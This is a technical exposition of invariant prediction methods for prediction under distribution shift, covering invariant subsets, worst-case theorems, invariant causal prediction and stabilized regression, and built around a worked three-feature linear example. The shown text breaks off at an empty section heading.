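# Choosing among invariant feature subsets: worst-case selection, stability averaging and regret

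## Environments, invariant subsets and a worked example

Invariant prediction is an approach in statistics and machine learning that aims to build models that work in settings different from those they were fitted on. For example, a hospital group may have patient records from three sites and need predictions at a fourth, where the patients, instruments and staff habits differ. The approach is to look for a set of input variables whose relation to the predicted quantity is the same at all the recorded sites, and to build the predictor on that set alone. The idea comes from causal inference, because the direct causes of a quantity form one such set. There are usually several others, and some predict much better than the causes do.

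### Environments, subsets and risk

A model predicts a target, Y, from features X1 to Xd. An environment is one setting (a site, an experiment, a period) with its own distribution of features and target. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016), in *Causal inference by using invariant prediction*, use the term broadly to include planned experiments, random disturbances at unknown places in the system, and observation under changed conditions. Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, studied liver samples from 57 inbred strains of mice, with one group on a low-fat diet and one on a high-fat diet, and used diet to define the environments. A researcher has data from a few training environments, but the predictor has to work across a wider family of environments, most of them unobserved.

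Each subset S of the features has a subset predictor, f_S(x) = E[Y | X_S = x_S], the expected value of Y given the features in S. Researchers estimate it on data pooled over the training environments, using any suitable regression method. The empty set is included, and its predictor is the mean of Y. With d features there are 2^d subsets, so ten features give 1,024.

A subset S of the features is invariant if the distribution of Y given the features in S is the same in every environment under consideration. Pfister and colleagues require only the same conditional mean. Peters and colleagues give an example from gene-knockout experiments in which Y is the activity of the gene YMR321C. Y varies clearly more in the knockout data than in the observational data, so the empty subset is not invariant. Among samples with equal activity of another gene, YPL273W, they found no significant difference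 in Y between the two kinds of data, so the subset containing only YPL273W is at least approximately invariant.

The risk of a predictor f in environment e is its expected squared error there, R_e(f) = E_e[(Y − f(X))²]. Its worst-case risk is the largest value of R_e(f) over a family of environments, and is defined only once that family is specified.

The predictor f_S built on an invariant subset S can have different risks in different environments, even though the relation between its features and the target stays the same. Its risk is the variance of Y given X_S, averaged over the feature values that occur in an environment. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) point out in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* that environments can differ in how often they contain feature values for which Y is hard to predict. If Y equals a function of its direct causes plus independent noise,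 however, the predictor built on those causes has the same risk in every environment, namely the variance of the noise.

### Why a feature can predict well and then fail

Kühne and colleagues give the example of an insurer who predicts claims from two features of a car, its number of safety devices and its colour. Both correlate with claims in past data. Customers can check prices online and change their car to get a lower price. Installing safety devices changes both the predicted and the true probability of a claim. Choosing a different colour may change only the prediction, which makes the insurer's model wrong about that customer in a way that no past record would have revealed.

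Features that the target influences are a common source of such trouble. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, analyse a feature Z = γY + noise, where the coefficient γ differs between environments. Z can be very informative in training, but a regression on the pooled data gives it a weight suited to the values of γ that happened to occur there. They prove that if γ scatters around zero, the pooled regression on all features has a higher average risk in new environments than a regression on the invariant features only. If γ scatters around some other value, the invariant regression has the lower average risk once γ varies enough between environments. If γ hardly varies around that value, leaving Z out discards useful information. The choice of features therefore depends on how much future environments will differ from the training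 data.

### Causal graphs, parents and blankets

A structural causal model is a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and its own noise term. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives a graph, assumed here to have no directed cycles. An intervention replaces the equation for one variable and leaves the others unchanged. For example, someone who disconnects a heater from its thermostat and runs it by hand intervenes on the heater, but the heater still warms the room in the same way. A mutable variable is a feature whose equation may change between environments. The equation for Y must stay the same across environments, and all the results below depend on that assumption.

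Take lung disease as the target, with this graph: smoking → disease → cough, disease → scan result, and pollen allergy → cough.

The causal parents of Y are its direct causes, here smoking alone. They form an invariant subset because interventions on variables other than Y do not change how Y depends on its direct causes.

The Markov blanket of Y is the smallest feature set that, once known, makes all other features uninformative about Y within one environment. It consists of the parents of Y, its children (the variables Y directly influences) and the other parents of those children. Here these are smoking, cough, scan result and allergy. Allergy is unrelated to lung disease on its own, but it is included because learning that a coughing patient has an allergy lowers the probability of disease, since the allergy may explain the cough.

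Now suppose that some clinics hand out cough medicine. Cough is then mutable, and a mild cough is weaker evidence of good health at a clinic with the medicine than at one without it. The stable blanket, which Pfister and colleagues introduced, avoids this problem. To find it, we remove the mutable children of Y and all their descendants (cough and, for instance, working days lost to coughing), then take the smallest subset of the remaining features that makes the rest of them uninformative about Y. In the example, this subset is smoking and the scan result. Allergy drops out with cough because it was informative only in combination with cough.

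The stable blanket contains the causal parents and lies inside the Markov blanket. It equals the Markov blanket if no feature is mutable, and shrinks to the parents if every feature is mutable. It is invariant, and Pfister and colleagues prove that no subset invariant over the whole family of environments has a lower average risk.

### The running example

The following model, adapted from a toy model of Pfister and colleagues, is small enough to solve by hand:

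- X1 = N1
- Y = X1 + N0
- X2 = Y + I + N2
- X3 = Y + N3

The noises N0 to N3 are independent standard normal variables. I equals a constant c within each environment, and c differs between environments. The two training environments have c = +1 and c = −1, with equal amounts of data and enough of it that sampling error can be ignored. For example, Y could be the severity of a disease, X1 an exposure that causes it, X3 the reading of an instrument that all sites calibrate alike, and X2 the reading of an instrument with a different offset c at each site.

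In the graph, X1 points to Y, Y points to X2 and X3, and I points to X2. Y's only causal parent is X1. Its Markov blanket is {X1, X2, X3}, and its stable blanket is {X1, X3}, because X2 is a mutable child of Y.

Of the eight subsets of the three features, the four without X2 are invariant, because c does not occur in the equations of X1, Y or X3. The four with X2 are not invariant. For example, given X2 alone, the expected value of Y is (2/3)(X2 − c), which changes with c.

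The risk of each invariant subset follows from a short calculation. With no features, the best prediction is 0 and the risk is the variance of Y, which is 2. With X1, the prediction is X1, the error is N0 and the risk is 1. With X3, the covariance with Y is 2 and the variance of X3 is 3, so the regression weight is 2/3 and the risk is 2 − 2²/3 = 2/3. With both features, the best prediction is their average, because X1 and X3 differ from Y by independent noise terms of variance 1. The error is then (N0 − N3)/2 and the risk is 1/2. In this example, the effect X3 predicts Y better on its own than the cause X1 does.

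Someone who ignores the environments would pool the data and regress Y on all three features. Let the weights be w1, w2 and w3. The prediction error is then

(1 − w1 − w2 − w3)·X1 + (1 − w2 − w3)·N0 − w2·(I + N2) − w3·N3.

Least squares makes this error uncorrelated with every feature. Zero correlation with X1 requires w1 + w2 + w3 = 1, which removes the first term and makes the coefficient of N0 equal to w1. In the pooled data I has variance 1, so I + N2 has variance 2, and zero correlation with X2 requires w1 = 2·w2. Zero correlation with X3 requires w1 = w3. The weights are therefore 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. In an environment with offset c, the error is 0.4·N0 − 0.2·N2 − 0.4·N3 − 0.2·c, and the risk is 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.04c² = 0.36 + 0.04c².

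The same calculation for the other subsets gives this table.

| Features | Weights | Invariant | Risk at offset c | Training (c = ±1) | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | yes | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| X1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| X3 | 2/3 | yes | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| X1, X3 | 1/2, 1/2 | yes | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| X2 | 1/2 | no | (3 + c²)/4 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| X1, X2 | 2/3, 1/3 | no | (5 + c²)/9 | 0.67 | 1.56 |
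| X2, X3 | 1/4, 1/2 | no | (7 + c²)/16 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| X1, X2, X3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | no | (9 + c²)/25 | 0.40 | 0.72 |

(For the subsets with X2 the table gives the best linear predictor. The exact expected value of Y in the pooled data is slightly curved, because the offset takes only two values, and would do a little better than 0.40 in training. For the invariant subsets the linear predictor is exact.)

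The regression on all three features has the lowest training risk, 0.40 against 0.50 for {X1, X3}. It loses that lead when 0.04c² exceeds 0.14, or |c| exceeds about 1.87. At c = 3 it is also worse than X3 alone, and beyond |c| = 4 it is worse than X1 alone. Over all offsets up to size C, its worst-case risk is 0.36 + 0.04C², which grows without bound, whereas the risk of {X1, X3} stays at 1/2. But at C = 1.5 its worst-case risk is only 0.45, so the non-invariant predictor is better even by the worst-case criterion. Training risk alone does not determine which subset predicts better under a shift, since {X2, X3} and {X1, X3} tie at 0.50 in training but {X2, X3} has twice the risk at c = 3.

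Larger offsets in training help the pooled regression. If the training offsets are +t and −t, the weight on X2 becomes 1/(3 + 2t²), and the regression outperforms {X1, X3} until |c| reaches √(2t² + 1.5). For t = 3, the weight is about 0.05 and the break-even point is about 4.4. The ratio of the break-even point to t falls from about 1.87 at t = 1 to 1.47 at t = 3, and approaches √2 (about 1.41) as t grows. Pfister and colleagues prove a general version of this limit for linear models, in which the pooled weights on all features outside the stable blanket go to zero as the training interventions grow without bound. The weights do not go to zero when the interventions are of ordinary strength.

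### Invariant causal prediction and its empty answer

Invariant causal prediction, the method that started this line of work, had a different purpose. Peters and colleagues wanted to find the causes of Y without knowing the graph or where the environments intervene. For each subset S, their method tests, at a level α such as 5%, the hypothesis that a single regression model on S, with the same coefficients and noise distribution, holds in every environment. It then outputs the intersection of the accepted subsets.

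With probability at least 1 − α, every feature in the output is a true cause, provided no environment intervenes on Y. The set of true causes is itself invariant, so a valid test accepts it with probability at least 1 − α, and when it does, the intersection of the accepted subsets contains only true causes. The guarantee depends only on the test of this one set, so it needs no correction for the number of subsets. Wrongly accepting other subsets does not invalidate the guarantee, because it can only make the intersection smaller.

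However, the intersection is often very small. In the running example, the accepted subsets are the empty set, {X1}, {X3} and {X1, X3}, so their intersection is empty. Peters and colleagues note that the search can stop as soon as the test accepts the empty set, because the intersection must then be empty. Returning the empty set is correct, since it contains no false causes, but useless for identifying causes.

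*Invariant Ancestry Search* (Mogensen, Thams and Peters, 2022) shows that, given perfect tests, the intersection includes a causal parent of Y only if the environments act directly on that parent or on an ancestor of Y that it directly causes. In the example, the environments act only on X2, an effect of Y, so the data don't show how Y responds when X1 shifts. A third training environment in which X1 has a different mean would fix this. The distribution of Y would shift with X1, so the empty set and {X3} would fail the test, and the intersection of {X1} and {X1, X3} would be {X1}, the true cause. As a predictor, though, {X1} has twice the risk of {X1, X3}, which is also invariant, because X3 carries stable information about Y without being a cause of it.

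Two refinements draw further conclusions from the accepted subsets, but neither helps in the running example. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (2017) proposes defining sets, which are the smallest sets of features that share at least one member with every accepted subset. In a study of fertility, one defining set consists of infant mortality and under-five mortality, so with high probability at least one of them is a direct cause, though the data are not enough to determine which. The running example has no defining set because the empty set is accepted, and no set shares a member with it. Mogensen and colleagues take the union of all minimally invariant subsets, which are invariant subsets that contain no smaller invariant subset. This union is always invariant and contains only direct or indirect causes of Y. In the running example the only minimally invariant subset is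 empty, so the union is too, and a prediction based on it has risk 2, the worst of the four.

Prediction needs a different rule, one that picks or combines the accepted subsets by how well they predict. The choice looks easy in the table, where {X1, X3} has the lowest risk of the four at every offset. It gets harder when the tests of invariance rest on little data, when an instrument that was stable in two environments drifts in a third, or when the risks of the invariant subsets vary between environments. The simplest rule is to use the invariant subset that predicts best in training. Pfister and colleagues prefer to average the predictors of all subsets that are both stable and predictive enough, so that the result doesn't depend on a single test. One can also choose the subset with the lowest estimated worst-case risk, or compare subsets by regret, the gap between a predictor's risk in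 an environment and the lowest risk that any predictor could reach there.

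## Choosing the most predictive invariant subset

When several subsets of the features are invariant in the training data, the obvious choice is the one that predicts best. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues test every subset for invariance, discard those that fail, and use the remaining subset with the lowest error on held-out data. In the running example this rule picks {X1, X3}. They also prove a worst-case theorem, which gives a good reason to predict from an invariant subset but doesn't justify preferring one invariant subset to another.

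### What has to hold in the test environment

The method works only if the distribution of Y given the features in S is the same in the test environment, where the predictor will be used, as in training. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues keep this assumption separate from invariance among the training environments. Researchers can test the latter, but they cannot test whether it extends to the test environment without values of Y from there. If several subsets are invariant in training and only some of them stay invariant, the training data cannot show which. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues think that nobody can say anything useful about an unseen environment without some assumption of this type.

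Their assumption is still weaker than the usual one in this area, covariate shift, which requires the distribution of Y given all the features to be the same everywhere. In the running example, covariate shift fails because the offset of X2 differs between sites, but the weaker assumption holds for {X1, X3}.

The causal parents of Y satisfy the assumption as long as no environment intervenes on Y. Other invariant subsets require further conditions. For example, {X1, X3} stays invariant only if every site calibrates the X3 instrument in the same way, and matching calibration at two training sites is weak evidence that a third will match.

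### The worst-case theorem and its proof

Let S be an invariant subset, and let Q_S be the family of all distributions of features and target in which Y given X_S is distributed as in training. (The distributions must also have densities with respect to one common product measure.) Everything else may change, including how often each value of X_S occurs and how the other features relate to Y. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that the subset predictor f_S has the lowest worst-case squared error over Q_S among all continuous functions of all the features.

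The proof imagines an adversary who makes the features in N useless:

1. Take any rival predictor f and any distribution Q in the family.
2. The adversary builds a new distribution Q′. It has the same joint distribution of X_S and Y as Q, and the same distribution of X_N, but X_N is now independent of X_S and Y. With a table of data, this amounts to shuffling the N columns among the rows. Y given X_S is unchanged, so Q′ also belongs to the family.
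3. Under Q′, for any fixed value of X_N, the rival f is just some function of X_S. No function of X_S has a lower squared error than f_S, so the risk of f under Q′ is at least that of f_S.
4. f_S ignores X_N, so its risk under Q′ equals its risk under Q.

So for every distribution in the family, there is another on which the rival f does at least as badly as f_S does on the first. The worst case of f is therefore no better than that of f_S.

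In the running example, suppose the adversary shuffles the X2 readings among the patients of a training site. The error of the pooled regression on all three features becomes 0.2·X1 + 0.6·N0 − 0.4·N3 − 0.2·X2, where X2 is now unrelated to the other terms. Its risk rises from 0.40 to 0.72, while the risk of {X1, X3} stays at 0.50. This shift is severe because the instrument's readings are no longer related to the patient. If the worst possible shift is a moderate change of offset, the pooled regression remains the better predictor, and the theorem protects against a shift that will not occur.

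Kühne and colleagues extend the theorem beyond squared error to every loss for which the true mean is the unique best prediction. For a target that is either 0 or 1, this includes the Brier score (the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome) and the log loss, so the result also applies to classification. In their version, f_S is the best among all measurable functions, not only continuous ones, provided its worst-case loss is finite.

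### Why the theorem does not rank the invariant subsets

The family Q_S depends on S. For {X1}, it contains the distributions that leave Y given X1 unchanged, and for {X1, X3}, those that leave Y given both features unchanged. Each subset's predictor is the best possible over its own family, even the empty set's, which is the mean of Y.

Two shifts in the running example show how much this matters. In the first, a site's X3 instrument breaks, which effectively shuffles its readings among the patients. In the second, a site enrols only patients whose X3 reading is close to 3. The table gives the risk of the four invariant predictors, all fitted on the original training data.

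| Situation | No features | X1 | X3 | X1, X3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sites | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| X3 readings shuffled | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.33 | 2.00 |
| Only patients with X3 near 3 | 4.67 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Shuffling X3 does not change the distribution of Y given X1, so this shift belongs to the family of {X1}. Under it, {X1} has half the risk of {X1, X3}. Selecting patients by their X3 reading does not change the distribution of Y given X1 and X3, but it does change the distribution of Y given X1, because among patients with the same exposure, those with high readings tend to have more severe disease. This shift therefore belongs to the family of {X1, X3}, and under it {X1} has more than three times the risk of {X1, X3}.

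The worst-case risk is 1 for {X1} and 1/2 for {X1, X3}, but each maximum is taken over that subset's own family of distributions, so the smaller value does not make {X1, X3} the safer choice. To rank the subsets, one has to fix a single family of possible environments and compare all the predictors on it.

Kühne and colleagues make the same objection to using the theorem in their own setting. The modeller's choice of subset does not affect which environments can arise, and Q_S may contain many distributions that cannot. For instance, no intervention on the features in the running example could produce the site that enrols by X3 reading, because such interventions never change the distribution of Y given its causes. If only interventions on the features are possible, {X1} has a risk of 1 in every environment, and the case for adding X3 depends on whether anyone could tamper with the X3 instrument.

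The "most predictive" part of the rule needs a different justification. If every accepted subset stays invariant and has the same risk in all environments, the subset with the lowest training risk also has the lowest risk in the test environment. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues describe the criterion as a design choice that depends on the application. If caution matters more than accuracy, they suggest keeping all the accepted subsets and reporting all their predictions, or the union of their confidence intervals. If there is a subset that stays invariant, its prediction is then included with high probability, though users don't learn which one it is.

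### The search and the invariance test

The algorithm of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues works as follows for each subset S:

1. Fit a linear regression of Y on the features in S, using part of the data pooled over the training environments. In their experiments this part is 40%.
2. Compute the residuals (observed Y minus predicted Y) on the remaining data.
3. Test whether the residuals have the same distribution in every training environment. Accept S if the p-value is above a threshold δ, usually 0.05.
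4. If S passes, record its mean squared error on the held-out data.

The algorithm then returns the accepted subset with the smallest recorded error. A nonlinear regression can replace the linear one without other changes. Kühne and colleagues call this selection rule IMP, for "invariant most-predictive", and cite the 2026 paper *Boosted control functions* by Gnecco, Peters, Engelke and Pfister for the term.

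Predicting from the intersection of the accepted subsets, as invariant causal prediction would suggest, gives very different results from using the most predictive subset. If all training environments are identical, every subset passes, so the intersection is empty and the prediction is the mean of Y. The most-predictive rule instead uses all the features, which is right if the test environment is identical too.

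The subset chosen can depend on the test used in step 3. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues offer two tests, and for normally distributed data they suggest Levene's test, which compares the variance of the residuals between environments. They argue that the means need no test because they are zero whenever the regression has an intercept, but an intercept guarantees this only for the pooled residuals, not for those in each environment. In the running example, the offset c enters the residual of the regression on all three features only as the constant −0.2·c. The residual therefore has the same variance at both training sites, but its mean is −0.2 at one and +0.2 at the other. Levene's test measures spread around each site's own centre, so it has no power to detect this difference, and the same holds for every other subset that contains X2. All eight subsets would usually pass, and the rule would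 return the full set, which is not invariant. The problem does not arise in their simulations, where every variable has mean zero in every environment.

Their other test avoids the problem. It treats the environment label as a random variable and checks whether the residual is independent of the label, using the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a kernel-based measure of dependence. HSIC responds to differences across environments in the mean, variance or shape of the residual's distribution. With enough data, the test rejects all four subsets that contain X2, and the rule returns {X1, X3}.

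The threshold δ determines how much the method relies on the pooled data. When δ is close to 0, every subset passes and the method reduces to ordinary regression on the subset that predicts best in the pooled data. When δ is close to 1, no subset passes, and in the experiments the algorithm then uses the subset with the largest p-value.

### Many features

A full search over d features fits and tests a regression for each of the 2^d subsets. With six training environments of 4,000 records each, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues report that the search took 0.067 seconds for six features and 1.57 seconds for ten. At the ten-feature search's time per subset, thirty features would take about 19 days.

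They propose two ways around this. One is to screen the features with the Lasso, a regression that sets the weights of weak features to exactly zero, and run the full search on the features that survive. They did this with yeast data, cutting the 6,169 candidate genes to ten. In the limit of infinite data, screening is harmless if it keeps the whole Markov blanket, because the most predictive invariant subset lies inside it (provided the data show no independences beyond those the graph implies).

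The other is a greedy search. It starts from the single-feature subsets and at each step considers the current subset's neighbours, which differ from it by one added or removed feature. If any neighbours pass the invariance test, the search moves to the one among them with the lowest error. Otherwise, it moves to the neighbour closest to passing, which is the one with the smallest test statistic. At the end, it picks the most predictive subset that passed during the search. The search took 1.21 seconds for thirty features. It is not guaranteed to find the best invariant subset, or any at all.

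### Simulations

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues first tested the rule on data with six features, of which three were causes of Y and three were effects. For each environment, they drew a new covariance matrix for the causes and changed the weights linking Y to its effects, but kept the equation for Y fixed. One cause also influenced the effects directly. Each environment had 4,000 records. They varied the number of training environments and repeated every setting 100 times.

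The rule had a lower error on new environments than pooled regression for every number of training environments tested. With more than four training environments, both the full and the greedy search recovered an invariant subset. With more than five, the full search did as well as a regression given the true causes. The conclusions were similar with 30 irrelevant features added and the Lasso applied before the full search. In a harder setting with 15 causes, 15 effects and only 1,000 records per environment, the full search was infeasible. The greedy search did better than the alternatives, several of which did so badly that predicting the mean of Y was competitive with them.

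These results are good evidence that the search can find an invariant subset when one exists, and that this takes about five environments in a problem with only six features. They are weak evidence about the choice among invariant subsets, because the full set of causes is in general the only invariant subset when everything except the equation for Y changes between environments, as it does in this design.

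A further simulation does bear on the choice. In it, they intervened on none, one, two or three of the effects of Y in the training environments. With no interventions, the rule always selected all the features. When they intervened on some effects, the rule left those out in a large share of the runs and usually kept the others. This is what the rule should do if the effects it kept are not intervened on in the test environment either. But the method can only exclude features that visibly shift in training. An effect of Y that first shifts in the test environment will usually be in the chosen subset, because effects of Y tend to be good predictors.

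### When some test records have labels

If researchers have even a small sample from the test environment with known values of Y, they can include it in the invariance test and so check the assumption about that environment. They may also want to use the features outside S, because they can now estimate how those features relate to Y there. In the running example, researchers at a new site with enough labelled records could estimate its offset c and subtract it from X2. The average of X1, X2 − c and X3 then has a risk of 1/3, compared with 1/2 for {X1, X3}.

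Rojas-Carulla and colleagues treat this as a missing-data problem. They delete the features outside S from the training environments, where their relation to Y may be different, and keep them in the test environment. They then fit one multivariate normal distribution to the combined data with the EM algorithm. Each iteration fills in the missing values with their expected values given Y, X_S and the current estimate of the covariance matrix, then re-estimates the matrix with a correction for the uncertainty in the filled-in values. They use the final matrix to compute a regression of Y on all the features. The training data provide reliable information about the relation between Y and X_S, and the test sample provides the rest. They choose the accepted subset S with the smallest five-fold cross-validation error on the labelled test records.

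They give no guarantee for this method, and its gains in their simulations were modest. With 50 to 1,000 labelled records per environment, it did well, but its error did not differ significantly from that of an existing multi-task method that learns shared features. It compared more favourably with a regression on the test environment's data alone. With 900 records per environment and the true causes given as S, the regression sometimes won by small margins, but when the EM method won, its margins were often larger.

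### When the test records have no labels

More often, we have features from the test environment but no values of Y. In *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*, Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues (2018) use such records instead of assuming that invariance in training carries over to the test environment.

They add to the causal graph a variable C that equals 0 in the training environments and 1 in the test environment. A subset A of the features is a separating set if it blocks every path between C and Y in the graph. Y given the features in A then has the same distribution in training and test. Among the separating sets, they use the one with the lowest training risk. However, nobody can test directly whether A separates C from Y, because Y is missing wherever C equals 1.

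Magliacane and colleagues therefore infer it from other facts. They mainly assume that C has no direct effect on Y, that any conditional independence involving Y in the training data also holds in the test environment, and that the independences in the data match those implied by the graph. They allow hidden common causes of the measured variables and don't need to know the graph.

One of their examples shows how the inference works. In the notation of the running example, and leaving X2 aside, suppose the training sites differ in their levels of exposure X1. Suppose the training data also show the following:

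- Y differs between the sites.
- Among patients with the same X1, Y no longer differs between the sites.
- Among patients with the same Y, X3 does not differ between the sites.

The site differences must then affect Y through X1, and X1 and Y cannot share a hidden cause, because holding X1 fixed would then make Y depend on site. X3 also cannot be a direct or indirect cause of Y. The new site does not act on Y directly, so it too can affect Y only through X1. {X1} is therefore a separating set, whatever else the new site changes.

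The larger subset {X1, X3} also passes every test in the training data, and it predicts better, so the most-predictive rule would choose it. That choice is wrong if the X3 instrument is different at the new site. The unlabelled records can reveal the problem. If patients with the same X1 have different X3 readings at the new site than at the old ones, the new site must be acting on X3 directly, because the site affects Y only through X1, which has been held fixed.

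In the implementation, an automatic theorem prover does this reasoning. The algorithm goes through the subsets in order of increasing training risk. For each one, the prover checks whether the assumptions and the observed independences imply that the subset separates C from Y. The result can be yes, no or undetermined. The algorithm uses the first subset with a yes, and if there is none, it makes no prediction.

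Magliacane and colleagues also claim that a separating set has the same risk in training and test. This holds if the variance of Y given the features is constant, as in the running example, but not in general.

The simulations used 200 random linear models with three measured variables, up to two hidden ones, and 1,000 records for each of three settings. The method gave an answer in 121 cases. In those cases, its errors under large interventions were lower than those of a baseline that chose features by their training performance with random forests. When the interventions were very weak, the method did worse than the baseline because it excluded useful features to avoid a shift that hardly existed. On blood measurements from mice with single genes knocked out, it abstained in 170 of 1,000 small prediction problems and performed about as well as the baseline in the rest. These data sets had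 only about ten mice per knockout, too few for reliable independence tests.

Under the weaker assumption, the method needs more computation and sometimes abstains. The implementation abstained in 79 of the 200 simulated problems and could handle about seven variables on a laptop, whereas the greedy search of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues handled thirty in about a second. However, the method can reject an accurate subset such as {X1, X3} before the first wrong prediction at the new site, which no amount of labelled data from the old sites would allow.

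## Averaging over stable and predictive subsets

The most-predictive rule uses a single subset, so its predictions can depend on a single test result. In the running example, suppose the invariance test gives the regression on all three features a p-value of 0.04. At a threshold of 0.05, the rule discards that subset and uses {X1, X3}. If a few patients in the sample had been different, the p-value might have been 0.06. The rule would then have used all three features, and its predictions would have depended on the offset of the X2 instrument at each new site.

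Pfister and colleagues therefore average the predictors of many subsets, a method they call stabilized regression. They argue that any check of invariance on limited data is uncertain, and that averaging over the subsets that pass reduces this uncertainty compared with choosing one. Averaging models is common in statistics. Random forests average many decision trees, and Bayesian model averaging weights models by how well they fit the data. In the running example, weighting by fit alone would put most of the weight on the regression that includes X2, because it has the lowest training risk. Stabilized regression gives weight only to subsets that also pass a stability test.

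### The estimator

The stabilized regression predictor is a weighted sum of subset predictors:

f_SR(x) = Σ_S w_S · f_S(x_S), with Σ_S w_S = 1.

The sum runs over all subsets S of the features. If K subsets pass both a stability cutoff and a predictiveness cutoff, each gets weight 1/K, and all others get weight 0.

The average is meant to approximate an ideal predictor, the one with the lowest pooled squared error among predictors built on subsets that are invariant over the whole family of environments. In the running example, the ideal predictor is (X1 + X3)/2. Several subsets can give the same ideal predictor. If we added a fourth feature X4 unrelated to the others, {X1, X3} and {X1, X3, X4} would make identical predictions with unlimited data. With limited data, their fitted predictions differ by estimation error, and averaging cancels part of it.

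Averaging can increase risk when a weaker subset also passes. For example, the average of the predictors for {X3} and {X1, X3} has a risk of 0.54, compared with 0.50 for {X1, X3} alone.

### The algorithm

Stabilized regression works as follows:

1. If there are many features, screen out those that look irrelevant.
2. List all subsets of the remaining features, or draw a random sample of them.
3. For each subset, fit a regression on the pooled training data and compute a stability score and a prediction score.
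4. Keep the subsets whose stability score is at least α_stab.
5. Find the most predictive of these, called Q, and use it to set a cutoff for the prediction score.
6. Average the predictors of the stable subsets that reach this cutoff, with equal weights.

Any regression method can serve in step 3, though Pfister and colleagues only tried linear regression.

The stability score of a subset S is the p-value of a test of the hypothesis that the expected value of Y given the features in S is the same in all training environments. With α_stab = 0.01, the test wrongly discards an invariant subset about 1% of the time. As with δ in the most-predictive rule, a higher cutoff is stricter.

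For linear models with normal noise, Pfister and colleagues suggest two tests. The Chow test checks whether separate regressions in two environments have the same coefficients, so it needs a correction for multiple testing when there are more than two. The other test, by Rajen Shah and Peter Bühlmann, scales the residuals to length 1. If the subset is invariant, the distribution of the scaled residuals does not depend on the unknown coefficients or noise variance, so we can simulate it and compare any statistic of the real scaled residuals with its simulated values. Pfister and colleagues use the differences between the environments' average residuals as the statistic. They recommend the Chow test for up to three environments and the simulation-based test for more, with α_stab between 0.01 and 0.1.

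Comparing average residuals is a good way to detect a changing offset such as that of X2, which Levene's test misses. But if every variable has mean zero in every environment and only the strength of a relation changes, the average residual is zero everywhere and the comparison has no power. Choosing a statistic therefore requires some idea of how environments differ.

The prediction score is the negative mean squared error, so higher is better. To set the cutoff, the algorithm draws many bootstrap data sets by sampling the training records with replacement, and recomputes the score of Q on each. With the usual setting α_pred = 0.01, the cutoff is the error that Q exceeds in only 1% of them. The algorithm keeps a stable subset if its error is no larger than the cutoff.

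In the running example, Q is {X1, X3}, with a risk of 0.50. With 100 training records in total, the cutoff is an error of about 0.68, so {X3}, at 0.67, has a fair chance of passing too. With 1,000 records, the cutoff is about 0.55 and only {X1, X3} passes. As the data grow, the average covers fewer subsets and the method gets closer to the most-predictive rule.

One weakness of the design is that the cutoff depends on the best subset that passed the stability test. Suppose the test wrongly passes the regression on all three features, which has a training risk of 0.40. With 1,000 records, the cutoff then drops to about 0.44, which excludes {X1, X3} and leaves only the unstable predictor in the average. With 100 records, the cutoff is about 0.54, so {X1, X3} stays in, and averaging the two predictors cuts the weight on X2 in half. Averaging therefore reduces the effect of a wrong test result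 only if the error from the small sample is large enough to keep the right subset in the average.

### Screening and sampling the subsets

Pfister and colleagues consider a full search feasible for up to about 15 features, which have 32,768 subsets. With more features, they first screen them, using either correlation with Y or the Lasso, and then draw random subsets of those that remain. They found it best to screen out as many features as possible without losing relevant ones. Capping the subset size and drawing most subsets at the likely size of a stable subset also helped. About 1,000 subsets were often enough in their simulations, but they recommend choosing the number from the data, as one chooses the number of trees in a random forest.

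Pfister and colleagues recommend defaults that depend on the purpose. For prediction with few features, they suggest screening with the Lasso down to as many features as computing time allows, then going through every subset. To explore which features matter, they suggest screening by correlation down to about half the number of records in the smallest environment, then sampling subsets up to a fixed size.

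Sampling subsets works better for averaging than for choosing one subset. In their study of mouse genes, Pfister and colleagues sampled 5,000 subsets of at most six genes from 50 screened genes, or about 0.03% of the 18 million possible subsets. The best subset was almost certainly not in the sample, but its genes could still appear in many of the good subsets sampled, and the average gives those genes weight.

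Screening is riskier because it ignores the environments. In the running example, X1 and X2 have the same pooled correlation with Y, 0.71, and X3 has 0.82. If we screened down to two features, X3 would stay and chance would decide between X1 and X2. If X2 stayed, the best remaining stable subset would be {X3}, with a risk of 0.67 instead of 0.50.

### Separating stable from unstable features

The average also yields a ranking of the features. Pfister and colleagues propose three importance scores:

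- The weight score of a feature is the total weight of the subsets that contain it.
- The coefficient score is the average absolute size of its regression coefficient over the surviving subsets, with the features scaled to be comparable and a coefficient of zero where a subset leaves the feature out. This works only for linear models.
- The permutation score is the relative increase in the squared error of the averaged predictor when we shuffle the feature's values among the records.

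To find out whether a feature is stable, they run the method twice. The first run uses both cutoffs, as normal, and should rank the stable blanket highest. The second drops the stability cutoff and scores each subset by its lowest error in any single environment, so a feature can count even if it predicts well in only one. This run should rank the whole Markov blanket highest. A feature that scores much higher in the second run probably belongs to what they call the non-stable blanket, the part of the Markov blanket outside the stable blanket. In the lung disease example, the non-stable blanket consists of cough and allergy.

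The table shows the coefficient scores in the running example with ample data. The surviving subset is {X1, X3} in the normal run and all three features in the other run.

| Feature | With stability cutoff | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| X2 | 0.00 | 0.40 | +0.40 |
| X3 | 0.87 | 0.69 | −0.17 |

Only X2 has a positive difference, as it should.

The ranking also gives a rough indication of cause and effect. Because the stable blanket contains the direct causes of Y, a feature with a large positive difference is unlikely to be a direct cause. A high score in the normal run is weaker evidence that a feature is a direct cause, because a child of Y that never shifts, such as X3, also scores high.

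### A simulation with 11 variables

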